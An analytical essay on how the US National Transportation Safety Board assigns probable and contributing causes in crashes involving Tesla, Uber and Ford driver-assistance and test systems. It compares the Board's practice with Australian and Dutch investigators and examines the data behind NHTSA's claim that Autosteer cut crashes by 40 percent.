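The manual's guidance on conclusions contains no test for deciding whether a failing is a cause or a contributing factor. The Williston, Tempe and Ford reports also present the cause statement directly after the findings, without defining either term.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, defines causes as events that led to the harm "alone, or in combination with others", as quoted in *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)*, a blog post by the consultancy Aerossurance. By that definition, Uber's weak supervision could count as a cause of the Tempe crash, since a cause does not have to be enough by itself.

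The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates air, sea and rail accidents, has a stricter procedure. According to ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, its investigators test whether a factor existed and whether it had an influence. A factor counts as contributing if, without it, one of these things would probably not have happened:

- the accident;
- harm as serious as the accident caused;
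- another contributing factor.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has no category for causes above contributing factors. Its investigators use a separate heading for factors that increased the risk but that they cannot show contributed to the crash.

The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) defines "probably" as a likelihood of more than 66 percent and calls its test "link-by-link" because investigators compare each factor with the next one in the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that better state oversight would have had a 70 percent chance of improving Uber's supervision, better supervision a 70 percent chance of keeping the operator off her phone, and an operator off her phone a 70 percent chance of preventing the crash. Every link passes the test, but the chance that state oversight would have prevented the crash through this chain is 0.7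 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. The ATSB accepts this because it aims to find safety problems, including remote ones, rather than to decide who was responsible.

Without such a rule, investigators have to choose where to stop looking for causes. *An Accident of History*, the historian Peter Galison's study of the Board's air crash reports, found them pulled between tracing an accident to one critical act and spreading it across organisations. His first example is the Air Florida jet that crashed into a Washington bridge in 1982. It took off with snow on its wings, and with too little thrust because ice had blocked a sensor and made a gauge read too high. Investigators also found that a de-icing truck had a non-standard nozzle, which left the fluid with 18 percent glycol instead of 30. Galison asks whether the clerk who bought the nozzle was responsible for the deaths.

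### The five cause statements

The table sorts what the Board wrote about each crash. "Cause" marks what it put in the probable cause itself.

| | Williston (2017) | Tempe (2019) | Mountain View (2020) | San Antonio (2026) | Philadelphia (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver or operator** | Cause: inattention due to overreliance on automation | Cause: failure to monitor the road and the system, due to distraction by her phone | Cause: no response, due to distraction (likely a phone game) and overreliance | Cause: no response, due to distraction (likely the navigation system) stemming from overreliance and disengagement | Cause: no response, due to alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction (likely a phone) stemming from overreliance and misuse. Contributing: speeding |
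| **Other road users** | Cause: lorry driver failed to give way | Contributing: impaired pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk | None | Contributing: position of the stopped car, whose driver may have stopped because of impairment | None |
| **Automation design** | Contributing to the overreliance: Autopilot allowed long disengagement and use against Tesla's guidance | None | Cause: Autopilot steered into the gore. Contributing: ineffective driver monitoring | Contributing: system could not detect and respond to the stopped car | See company |
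| **Company** | None named separately | Contributing: Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight of operators and measures against complacency | None named separately | None named separately | Contributing: Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise |
| **Road and police agencies** | None | None | Severity only: highway patrol did not report the damaged attenuator, and Caltrans was slow to repair such equipment | None | None |
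| **Regulator** | None | Contributing: Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing | None | None | None |

The Board cited the person in the driver's seat in every probable cause. It cited a regulator only once, and that was a state transport department rather than NHTSA.

### When the software counts as a cause

Mountain View is the only one of the five crashes in which NTSB included the automation's behaviour in the probable cause. The Board may have treated the other four differently because, in those crashes, something was already in the car's path and the system did not react to it. The Mountain View Tesla would probably have stayed in its lane without Autopilot's steering, whereas the Fords would have hit the stopped cars without automation too, unless their drivers had reacted.

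The Board treats a driver's failure to react as a cause in all five cases. Whether it counts a failure to act as a cause seems to depend on who had the duty to act. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road, and in the Tempe crash, Uber had given that job to the operator. The cause statements therefore depend partly on how carmakers and test companies divide the work between people and software, a design decision that the Board often criticises.

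The Board has also been inconsistent in how it treats detection failures. At Williston, NTSB found that the Tesla was not designed to identify the crossing lorry, but left this out of the cause statement. In San Antonio, it listed the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the stopped Honda as a contributing factor. It listed no such factor for the Philadelphia crash, although the same report found that both crashes were likely beyond what the Fords' collision-avoidance systems could handle.

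Speed may explain the difference between the two Ford crashes. The San Antonio driver was about 5 mph over the limit, and the Philadelphia driver was about 27 mph over. NTSB found that if the Philadelphia driver had been traveling at 45 mph, the systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or make the crash less severe. This supports citing her speed, but it does not justify omitting the system's limits at the speed BlueCruise allowed.

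The Board instead blamed Ford for how it combined BlueCruise with its speed-limit feature, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control. Ford did not require drivers to turn this feature on, and those who did could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. Investigators inferred that it was off in Philadelphia because the car was going faster than 65 mph, the most that setting permits in a 45 mph zone. If Ford had required the feature but kept the 20 mph allowance, the car could still have been travelling at 65 mph. In the worst case, a driver at that speed would have first seen the stopped car from 209 feet away and, after taking 2 seconds to react, would have had about 18 feet left to brake. The design weakness therefore lies mostly in the allowance. The Board recommended (H-26-6) that Ford set appropriate tolerances and stop drivers from turning off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise.

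### The software's absence from the Tempe statement

In its cause statement for the Tempe crash, the NTSB listed Uber's risk assessment and supervision, but not the software's failure to recognise Elaine Herzberg or its one-second delay in braking. The Board left these out because, as it reasoned in its findings, a system under development is bound to fail, so the risk depends on the safeguards around it.

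The reasoning works less well for braking. Uber chose to withhold hard braking when a crash had become unavoidable, and the Board found only that this "increased the safety risks" of testing on public roads. That finding is close to the ATSB's separate category for factors that raised the risk. But full braking from the moment the software recognised the emergency could have cut the impact speed by more than half, so the design probably made Herzberg's injuries worse. That would be enough to make the design a contributing factor under the ATSB's definition.

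The order of the other items is also open to question. The Board found that Uber's safety culture had created conditions that contributed to the operator's long distraction. It could have put the company's supervision in the probable cause beside her phone use, as it has done in an aviation case. When a Boeing 737 Max 9 lost a door plug in January 2024, the immediate reason was missing bolts, but the Board's probable cause included Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its staff adequately, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service.

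One possible reason for the different treatment is that Boeing controlled the process its workers were following, or failing to follow, while the Uber operator knew she was breaking a rule. The distinction is reasonable, but Uber also had some control over her behaviour, since it kept half of the operators it caught breaking the phone policy.

### The damaged barrier at Mountain View

For the Mountain View crash, the Board cited the crushed attenuator and the failures of the highway patrol and Caltrans in a separate sentence about the severity of Walter Huang's injuries. It did not list either agency as contributing to the crash itself.

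This separation is accurate, since the barrier played no part in the car leaving its lane. But The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported the Board's finding that Huang would likely have survived if a working attenuator had been in place. If so, the two agencies' failures were as necessary to his death as Autopilot's steering was. A reader looking only for the cause of the crash could miss this. Under the ATSB's definition, which covers serious consequences as well as the accident, the damaged attenuator would be an ordinary contributing factor.

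### Arizona and NHTSA

Arizona did not require Uber to submit anything before testing in Tempe. The state required a written statement only from companies that tested cars with nobody inside, and Uber always had an operator on board. After the crash the state withdrew Uber's permission to test, but when the Board adopted its report, other companies could still test there as Uber had.

The Board compared Arizona with two stricter states. Since 2014, California had required companies to obtain permits, train operators and report crashes. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018 that asked any company testing above 25 mph to use a second person or give a single operator enhanced training. That condition would have applied to Uber's testing in Tempe, which used one operator at up to 45 mph. Pennsylvania required all six applicants to supply more information before it issued their permits.

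The case that Arizona's inaction contributed to the crash is still weak. Pennsylvania had no guidance when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the Tempe crash, and wrote its guidance partly in response to that crash. If the same crash had happened there, the Board could have written the same about Pennsylvania. The Board also acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules make testing safer. It criticised the state's "shortcomings" in its finding on Arizona, but connected them to the crash only in the cause statement.

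The Board made similar criticisms of NHTSA but did not name it in the probable cause statement. NHTSA's policy invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, but the agency did not evaluate those it received. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California. The Board found the process inadequate and recommended that NHTSA make the assessments mandatory (H-19-47) and review them (H-19-48). NHTSA (2020) declined to require them, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information and that the voluntary approach was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety.

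The Board again left NHTSA out of the cause statements in 2026, although its findings support including the agency. It found that the lack of federal guidance on Level 2 systems "has led to safety-critical design gaps", and it listed one such gap, Ford's speed control, as contributing to the Philadelphia crash. If causes are traced link by link, the missing guidance contributed too. The Board recommended that the Department of Transportation write guidelines (H-26-1), including maximum speeds based on what a system can handle. BlueCruise allowed up to 113 mph when the driver's hands were on the wheel.

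### What individual Members added

Bruce Landsberg, who filed the only separate statement in the Tempe report, divided responsibility more widely than the cause statement does. He criticised the operator and Uber's managers, but also stressed Herzberg's part, noting that there was a crosswalk about 300 feet away and that tests had found about ten times a therapeutic dose of methamphetamine in her body. He expected some people to call this victim-blaming, and replied that everyone bears some responsibility for their own safety. His sharpest criticism was of NHTSA, which he urged to "put safety first and technology advancement second".

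Christopher Hart, joined by Sumwalt, had gone further on design in a statement in the Williston report. He agreed with the probable cause but described the crash as an example of automation introduced "because we can", without enough thought for the people using it. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot only on "highways and limited access roads", and Hart noted that the road at Williston was arguably a highway. He wrote that few owners read the manual and that the name Autopilot could lead them to think the car needed no supervision. He was also troubled by systems that stop the car in its lane when a driver ignores the warnings, because another vehicle could hit it.

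### Does naming the driver hide the design?

Aerossurance criticises the Board for concentrating on individuals' errors instead of the conditions that led to them. Citing the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, it argues that an investigation should start from human error rather than treat it as a cause. Hart's statement supports this view of Williston. If a design makes inattention likely, replacing the driver will not prevent the next crash.

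The cause statements answer part of this criticism because most of them include the design or the company somewhere. Tempe headlines named Uber's safety culture as well as the driver. But the order still matters to a reader who assumes that contributing factors are less important, and the Board itself does not use the terms consistently. In a press release on the Ford crashes, NTSB (2026) said that the drivers' overreliance had "contributed to both crashes", but the report puts overreliance in the probable cause.

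The Board's main defence is that assigning these labels is not the purpose of an investigation, and its guidance for parties calls safety recommendations the most important product of its work. The recommendations do go well beyond the cause statements. All six from Tempe went to organisations, including two to NHTSA, which the cause statement does not mention. After Williston, the Board asked six carmakers to stop their systems from working on unsuitable roads (H-17-41). Ford made no Level 2 cars then and was not among them, but it later limited hands-free BlueCruise to approved motorways, and the Board credited it for this.

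However, this defence depends on companies and regulators acting on the recommendations. Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla had not answered the Board two years after Williston, while the Board rated the other carmakers' responses acceptable. When a company or regulator ignores a recommendation, the cause statement may be what the public remembers from the report. The Board would lose little by explaining, in a sentence or two, why it classified each item as it did.

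### The Dutch approach

The Dutch Safety Board published *Who is in control?*, a report on driver assistance, on 28 November 2019, nine days after the US National Transportation Safety Board adopted its report on the Tempe crash. The Dutch investigators had studied the technology in general for two years, so they did not have to assign a probable cause to a particular crash. They combined accident investigations with a literature review and discussions with experts, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Who's in control?* (2021).

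Connected Automated Driving's *Who is in control?* reports that manufacturers often released systems before they were fully mature and kept developing them afterwards, so drivers did not always understand why a car had reacted or failed to react. About half of new cars had some form of driver assistance, but the investigators concluded that governments and industry were neglecting it in favour of future self-driving cars, according to NL Times' *Gov't, car industry too focused on self-driving cars, not enough on safety* (2019). Pitane Blue, a Dutch transport news site, added that official vehicle requirements were poorly suited to these systems and that too little was being learned from accidents.

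The investigators also attributed the driver's behaviour partly to the design. *Who is in control?* (Berends, 2020), a presentation for the Dutch board, listed slower responses and reduced alertness as features of the driver's new role and called for foolproof design. The American Board reached much the same view of complacency, but had to express it in a sentence about what one driver failed to do.

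A general study can treat manufacturers, regulators and drivers together without ranking them, but it cannot show as precisely as a crash investigation how a weakness led to a death. The Tempe investigators could follow the software's decisions to a tenth of a second, so their report gives much firmer evidence about Uber's design, even though the cause statement does not mention it.

The Dutch investigators also depended on others to act. The European Transport Safety Council welcomed their report and urged the European Commission to review how it approved such systems. The carmakers' associations responded to the recommendation addressed to them, and a Dutch official praised their commitment to road safety in a letter of February 2022, *Response to report by Dutch Safety Board 'Who is in control?'* (2022).

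### The criminal case in Arizona

Whether anyone had committed a crime in the Tempe crash was a question for prosecutors, separate from what caused it. In March 2019, eight months before the Board adopted its report, prosecutors in Yavapai County, Arizona, concluded that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

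The outcome matches the order in which the Board listed the causes, but the Board's statement cannot have influenced the decision on Uber, which was made earlier. More likely, the evidence against one person was easier to fit to an offence. Video and streaming records showed what the operator did that night, whereas Uber's failings were spread over many managers and months, and no federal or state rule required the safeguards the company lacked.

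## Later Tesla investigations: Culver City, Delray Beach, Spring and Katy

The Board gave similar explanations for the Williston and Mountain View crashes. In each, the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot and stopped watching the road, and Tesla's design had allowed it. The Board applied this reasoning to two more Tesla crashes, at Culver City and Delray Beach, where it mostly fits. In the Spring and Katy crashes, the evidence pointed to the drivers rather than to Tesla's software, which had at first appeared to be at fault.

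### Culver City: a fire engine hidden by the vehicle ahead

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following a large SUV or pickup in a carpool lane in Culver City, California. A fire engine attending an earlier collision on the other side of the motorway stood diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. The vehicle ahead changed lanes to go round it, and the Tesla then sped up and hit the fire engine.

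The table shows the last 15 seconds, as given in NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019). Tesla downloaded the data from the car wirelessly and gave them to the Board.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 | 9 to 18 | The Tesla followed one vehicle, 30 to 46 feet ahead |
| 7 to 4 | 21 | It followed a second vehicle, and the gap shrank from 148 to 108 feet |
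| 4 to 3 | About 21 | The second vehicle moved into the next lane |
| 3 to 0 | 21 to 31 | The Tesla detected no vehicle ahead and sped up |
| 0.49 | Not given | It detected a stationary object and warned the driver |
| 0 | 30.9 | It hit the fire engine |

The car accelerated because it no longer had a vehicle to follow and the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph in a 65 mph zone, though he told investigators he had set it to 65. Automatic braking never activated. As at Williston, it needed the radar and camera to agree, and Tesla told the Board that an unusual vehicle shape could delay or prevent recognition. Investigators had no camera data, so they could not tell which sensor had missed the obstacle. Tesla's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake when the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed a stationary one, but it emphasized this risk at speeds above 50 mph, and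 this car was travelling at less than 31 mph.

Nobody was hurt, so investigators could interview the driver. He had owned the car for six months and had chosen it for Autopilot, but he had not read the manual. He said he was drinking coffee and eating a bagel, with one hand on his knee and touching the wheel. He had told a police officer that the radio distracted him, but was less sure when the Board asked. A witness driving alongside thought he was looking down at a phone or other device. His phone records showed no calls or texts, but did not cover app use. He had noticed the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the fire engine.

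Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the 66-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time. In the last 3 minutes 41 seconds, it detected no hands and gave no warning. At motorway speed, it would have displayed a message after three minutes without detecting hands while following another vehicle. But the car had slowed to below 25 mph, and Tesla had set the limit at ten minutes for those speeds.

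The Board treated the long period without hands on the wheel as a sign of overreliance. This inference is the weakest part of its reasoning, because the Board itself had called steering-wheel torque a poor measure of engagement, and the sensor might have missed a light touch. The driver's account is better evidence that he was not watching the road.

The Board concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the collision or made it less severe. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds supports this, with a margin of only about 15 feet. The car covered about 115 feet in the last three seconds before the collision. If it had kept accelerating for the 2 seconds the driver took to react, and he had then braked at 0.9 g, the car would have stopped in about 100 feet.

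In its probable cause, the Board cited the driver's failure to react, which it attributed to inattention and overreliance on Autopilot. It also cited his use of Autopilot against Tesla's guidance, and a design that let him stop attending to the driving. In the Williston investigation, the Board had listed the same design weakness only as a contributing factor. It did not explain the change, but the ten-minute limit is unusually direct evidence for giving the design more weight here.

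Tesla replied in an emailed statement, quoted by Fortune, that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance", and that the system repeatedly reminds drivers to pay attention and locks out those who ignore the warnings. This does not address the Board's criticism, because an average over billions of miles cannot show that the design was sound in this crash, and the driver received no warning in the final minutes.

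### Delray Beach: a second Tesla under a trailer

The crash at Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 closely resembled the one at Williston. According to the NTSB, the lorry slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, then crossed US Highway 441 at about 11 mph. The Tesla driver neither braked nor steered. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, lost its roof and coasted for 1,680 feet.

The Board again named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors:

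- Tesla's design, which let the driver disengage;
- Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions for which it had designed it;
- NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that carmakers had built in such limits.

The last two closely match what the Board had requested after Williston. *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, a summary by the European Transport Safety Council, lists both the limits and a method of verifying them among the 2017 recommendations. At Delray Beach, the Board in effect treated inaction on its advice as having contributed to a death. Of the Board's reports on Level 2 crashes covered here, only the Delray Beach report names NHTSA in its cause statement.

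The case against Tesla is strong because the company knew from the Williston crash how Autopilot could fail on a road with crossing traffic. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on such roads, the driver would have had to steer and would probably have been watching the road. The link to NHTSA is less direct, since a method of checking carmakers' safeguards would have helped only if the agency had then got Tesla to change its cars.

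It is also less certain than at Williston that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. The impact point suggests that about 45 feet of the lorry had already crossed the car's path, which would take just under three seconds at 11 mph. A driver who took 2 seconds to react after the lorry entered his lane would still have hit it at about 50 mph. To avoid it, he would have needed to notice earlier that the lorry was not stopping. The actual driver neither braked nor steered away, which still suggests that he was not watching.

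### Spring: an empty driver's seat

On the night of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, Texas, after travelling about 550 feet from its owner's home. It hit a tree and caught fire, killing the owner and his passenger. First responders found nobody in the driver's seat. Shepardson and Jin reported for Reuters that local police said they believed nobody had been driving. The police statement drew wide media attention to Tesla's driver assistance.

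The Board's investigators tested this in three ways, first by taking a similar car to the same road. Autopilot needs both cruise control and Autosteer, its steering function, and the NTSB reported in May 2021 that only cruise control would turn on there. Tesla had told investigators that Autopilot could not work on a road without lane markings, and the Board wrote in its final report, quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2023), that the test had confirmed this. The test let investigators check Tesla's claim without relying on the company's data.

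Investigators then examined the steering wheel and the event data recorder. In October 2021 the NTSB announced that both front seats had been occupied and that an impact had damaged the wheel. According to an AP report in Fortune (2023), the Board concluded that the driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the crash. Nobody saw him move, but the damaged wheel is hard to explain if the driver's seat was empty.

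The recorded data showed no use of Autopilot while the man owned the car. The fire had destroyed the car's main storage device, so this history presumably came from Tesla. IoT World Today's *Tesla Autopilot Not at Fault in Fatal Crash, Safety Probe Finds* reports that data from Tesla also showed the car accelerating from 39 to 67 mph in about three seconds before it hit the tree at about 57 mph.

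The road test alone did not rule out that the cruise control was on, but the acceleration makes it very unlikely, since at Culver City the cruise control had gained only 10 mph in three seconds. NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as the driver's excessive speed and loss of control, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines, and does not mention automation in that finding. The Williston reasoning about overreliance on automation did not apply, because the system was very likely off.

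### Katy: an accelerator pressed to the floor

The Katy crash of 19 June 2026 is harder to classify because the automation was on. The driver told police that he had been using self-driving software. In its preliminary report of 15 July, the NTSB confirmed that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but found that he had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right. Security cameras recorded the car going straight on, and according to its data it was travelling at more than 70 mph at impact.

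Tesla had already given the same explanation. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the software, TTNews reported. According to the local news site Covering Katy, Tesla gave its account four days after the crash, a day before the Board announced its investigation. Tesla was therefore probably not yet bound by a party agreement like the one it broke in the Mountain View investigation. It has since become a party to the investigation, along with the county sheriff's office.

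The Board's findings may be only partly independent corroboration of Tesla's account, although Covering Katy also described them as independent. Investigators could read the pedal position and speed from the event data recorder themselves, but they probably needed Tesla's help to tell whether the automation had been on.

A preliminary report can establish what the instruments recorded, though the Board may still correct details, as it did at Tempe and Mountain View. The Katy report leaves several questions open:

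- why the driver pressed the accelerator, and whether he mistook it for the brake;
- whether the software was still steering while he held the pedal down;
- whether the car warned him or tried to brake.

Overriding the speed control need not switch off the steering, so the software may still have been steering. If it was, the Board would have to ask why it did not turn at the junction, although at more than 70 mph it probably could not have. TTNews paraphrased Elluswamy as saying the system "wasn't engaged", while the Board found that the driver overrode an engaged system. Both accounts may describe the same events, but they suggest different answers about whether the software was still steering.

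Condon reported that the finding suggested the software was not to blame. That is a reasonable reading of the data, but the Board has not adopted it. On its usual timetable, the Board would publish its final report between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the Board published anything. Police had noted that he was not drunk and was cooperating, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

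### What became of H-17-41 and H-17-42

After Williston, the Board had asked Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo to limit the conditions in which drivers could use Level 2 systems (H-17-41) and to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged (H-17-42). According to KQED, Robert Sumwalt, the Board's chairman, suggested using GPS maps to limit where the systems worked. Tesla said that it would evaluate the recommendations as its technology evolved, and that Autopilot improved safety overall.

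After the Williston crash, Tesla shortened the time before Autopilot's hands-off warning and made the timing depend partly on the type of road, according to ETSC's summary. But drivers could still turn Autopilot on at Delray Beach, and it still used steering-wheel torque to measure attention. The software in the Culver City car, installed in December 2017, allowed two or three minutes without hands on the wheel at motorway speed. By August 2019, Tesla had cut the low-speed limit from ten minutes to two.

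Tesla had still not answered H-17-42 when the Board published its Culver City report that month. The Board repeated the recommendation to all six carmakers after the Mountain View investigation. In its March 2026 report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB listed one carmaker's response as unacceptable and the other five as acceptable. It did not name the company, which is most likely Tesla.

H-17-41 has also become harder to apply. Tesla's instructions once excluded city streets and residential areas from Autosteer's intended use, yet by 2026 its drivers could use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on a residential street in Katy. A carmaker can meet the recommendation by restricting where a system works, or by declaring the system designed for more kinds of road, as Tesla appears to have done. The Board would then have to ask whether the system is good enough for those roads, which H-17-41 does not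 address.

### Tesla's design compared with Ford's

In the 2026 report, the Board cited two Ford safeguards as partial examples of what it had asked for. Ford used a camera to track the driver's gaze and restricted hands-free BlueCruise to approved motorways. The Teslas the Board had investigated had neither safeguard. Ford's restriction would have prevented hands-free driving on the road at Delray Beach, where lorries could cross at a farm entrance.

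Drivers can use the hands-on version of BlueCruise on most roads with suitable lane markings. It monitors their gaze as well as their hands, but it leaves the choice of road largely to them, as Tesla did. The Board acknowledged that the Fords were newer than the Teslas, so the comparison does not show how Fords compare with current Teslas.

Limiting where Autopilot could be used would not have helped at Culver City, because Tesla considered that motorway suitable. Both Ford crashes also happened on approved motorways, and in both the camera had classified the driver as attentive just before impact. In all three crashes, the car hit a stationary vehicle that its driver was not watching for, a weakness that neither recommendation can remove.

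The Board therefore put more emphasis in 2026 on designs that keep drivers involved, such as steering shared between driver and car. It cited a survey of owners of three carmakers' systems, in which 12 to 52 percent, depending on the system, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. This suggests that design and marketing affect what drivers expect, though owners who want a self-driving car may also choose certain brands.

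At Williston, however, the Board had found that the driver did not understand Autopilot's limits, so it went too far when it later wrote that unfamiliarity with the systems had not been a factor in any of its earlier Level 2 investigations. The Culver City driver fits the claim better. He told investigators that the name "Autopilot" was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself, yet he failed to see a fire engine with its lights flashing.

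## NHTSA's Williston defect investigation and the 40 percent claim

NHTSA examined Autopilot and found no defect eight months before the NTSB criticised the system's design in its Williston report. NHTSA's investigation, PE16-007, covered 43,781 Tesla Model S and Model X cars and ran from 28 June 2016 to 19 January 2017. In its closing report, NHTSA also claimed that the cars' crash rate had fallen by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function. Tesla was still quoting the figure more than a year later, but the underlying data do not support it.

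### What a defect investigation asks

A carmaker must recall vehicles that have a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA investigates possible defects first through a preliminary evaluation and then, if the evidence warrants it, through an engineering analysis, which it must open before it can seek a recall. According to Fortune (2022), NHTSA usually decides within a year of opening the engineering analysis whether to seek a recall or close the case. The Williston investigation ended at the preliminary evaluation.

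NHTSA usually looks for a pattern of failures across a group of vehicles, but a vehicle does not have to malfunction to be defective. In a footnote to its closing report, NHTSA cited a 1975 court ruling against General Motors, under which a risk that arises from owners misusing a vehicle can count as a defect if the misuse is reasonably foreseeable. NHTSA therefore had to consider whether drivers would predictably stop watching the road, and whether Tesla had done enough about it.

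### Why NHTSA closed the case

NHTSA compared Tesla's automatic emergency braking with other carmakers' systems. None of the carmakers it asked had designed their systems to brake for crossing traffic, so it considered the Williston crash outside what Tesla's system could be expected to handle. This is reasonable for the braking alone, but the car would also steer itself on a road where lorries crossed, and NHTSA did not assess that combination. It said designers of Level 2 systems should consider restricting them on unsuitable roads, and noted that Tesla "does not prevent operation on any road types", but left the choice of road to the driver. The NTSB disagreed, and asked carmakers to build in such restrictions.

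NHTSA found that Tesla explained the system's limits in the owner's manual, in an agreement that drivers had to accept before using Autosteer, and in a message each time they turned it on. If the car did not detect the driver's hands, it gave escalating warnings for 30 seconds before it began to slow down. In September 2016, while the case was open, Tesla changed the timing of these warnings and added a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip if the driver did not respond adequately. NHTSA counted this in Tesla's favour. The new rule might have stopped the Williston driver, who had repeatedly let the warnings reach the first chime, but NHTSA did not report how many lapses the rule allowed.

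NHTSA's reasoning about foreseeable misuse was weaker. It estimated that the Williston driver had been distracted for at least seven seconds, and called distractions of that length "uncommon, but foreseeable". It then ordered Tesla to describe the kinds of misuse the company had considered when designing Autopilot. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. NHTSA concluded that Tesla appeared to have addressed the unreasonable risk from such misuse.

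Tesla had clearly thought about misuse, but NHTSA described no tests of whether the warnings kept drivers attentive, only tests of how the car responded to other vehicles. The driver in Williston had hardly touched the wheel, according to the car's log, so the warnings apparently did not work there. NHTSA cautioned that closing the case "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists".

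### How NHTSA calculated the 40 percent

NHTSA compared how often the cars crashed before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, which many of them received as a wireless software update. For each period, it divided the number of airbag deployments by the miles driven. It published the two rates in a chart and released the underlying data later. The data show that the rate fell 39 percent, from 1.33 deployments per million miles before installation (86 in 64.8 million miles) to 0.81 afterwards (192 in 235.9 million miles).

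Airbag deployments are a convenient measure because a car can report them automatically, but they leave out most crashes. NHTSA calculated in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. It also noted that Tesla does not learn of every serious crash, because a car may have no mobile signal or a damaged antenna. These gaps would not necessarily distort a comparison, as long as Tesla missed the same share of crashes before and after installation.

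The mileage data was a bigger problem. NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last mileage reading before installation and the next one after it, and for many cars one or both were missing. NHTSA counted the miles up to the earlier reading as "before" and the miles from the later reading as "after", and left out the miles in between. If a car had no earlier reading, NHTSA counted no "before" miles for it, but still counted any crashes it had before installation.

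Suppose that 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before an update and 10,000 miles after it, and that the update makes no difference to safety. In each period the cars cover 10 million miles and have 10 crashes, a rate of 1 per million miles. Now suppose that half the cars have no mileage reading from before the update. If an analyst counts their "before" miles as zero but keeps their crashes, the "before" rate doubles to 2 per million, because the 10 crashes are divided by only 5 million miles. The "after" rate is still 1, so the update appears to have halved the crash rate.

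### The 2019 reanalysis

Quality Control Systems Corporation, a small data analysis company in Maryland, requested NHTSA's data in February 2017 and sued for it in June. NHTSA refused the request in July, arguing that releasing the data would harm Tesla's competitive position. The government released the data in November 2018, after a court ruled against it.

Quality Control Systems' *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) groups the cars by the mileage readings Tesla supplied. The table gives each group's airbag deployments, the miles NHTSA counted, and the resulting deployment rate per million miles.

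| Readings around installation | Cars | Before installation | After installation | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million miles | 64 in 52.8 million miles | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| One before and one after, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million | 1.59 | 0.71 |
| Only one after | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million | None | 0.59 |
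| None (NHTSA assumed Autosteer was there from the start) | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million | None | 0.77 |
| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 in 64.8 million | 192 in 235.9 million | 1.33 | 0.81 |

Eighteen of the 86 deployments before installation had no corresponding mileage. In the second group, NHTSA left out about 59 million miles driven between the two mileage readings, 2.6 times the "before" miles it counted for those cars.

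A rough calculation from these totals shows how much the result depends on the missing miles. If the comparison covers only the 14,595 cars in the first two groups, which have miles before and after installation, the fall shrinks from 39 percent to 11 percent. Nobody knows how the second group's ignored miles divide between the two periods, but if half belong to each, the rates become 0.72 before and 0.75 after, and the fall disappears.

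Only the 5,714 cars in the first group, 13 percent of the total, had complete mileage. Their rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles. This is weak evidence that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. The group had only 96 deployments, and the 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1.04 to 2.4, barely excluding 1, which would mean no change. The sample may also be skewed, because cars wrecked before the update never received Autosteer and would be missing from the data, making the earlier period look safer than it was. Quality Control Systems also found, oddly, that cars that drove further were less likely to crash, and it cautioned that it could not judge how trustworthy the data were.

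### The replies, and what neither analysis can show

NHTSA had backed away from the claim before the reanalysis appeared. After the Mountain View crash in March 2018, Tesla cited the figure as a government finding that Autopilot reduced crashes. According to Insurance Journal (2018), NHTSA responded in May that it had made only a "cursory comparison" and "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". It said it had wanted to check whether cars with Autosteer had higher crash rates, which could have justified further investigation. If so, the error matters more, because the only cars with complete mileage data showed the kind of rise NHTSA was checking for.

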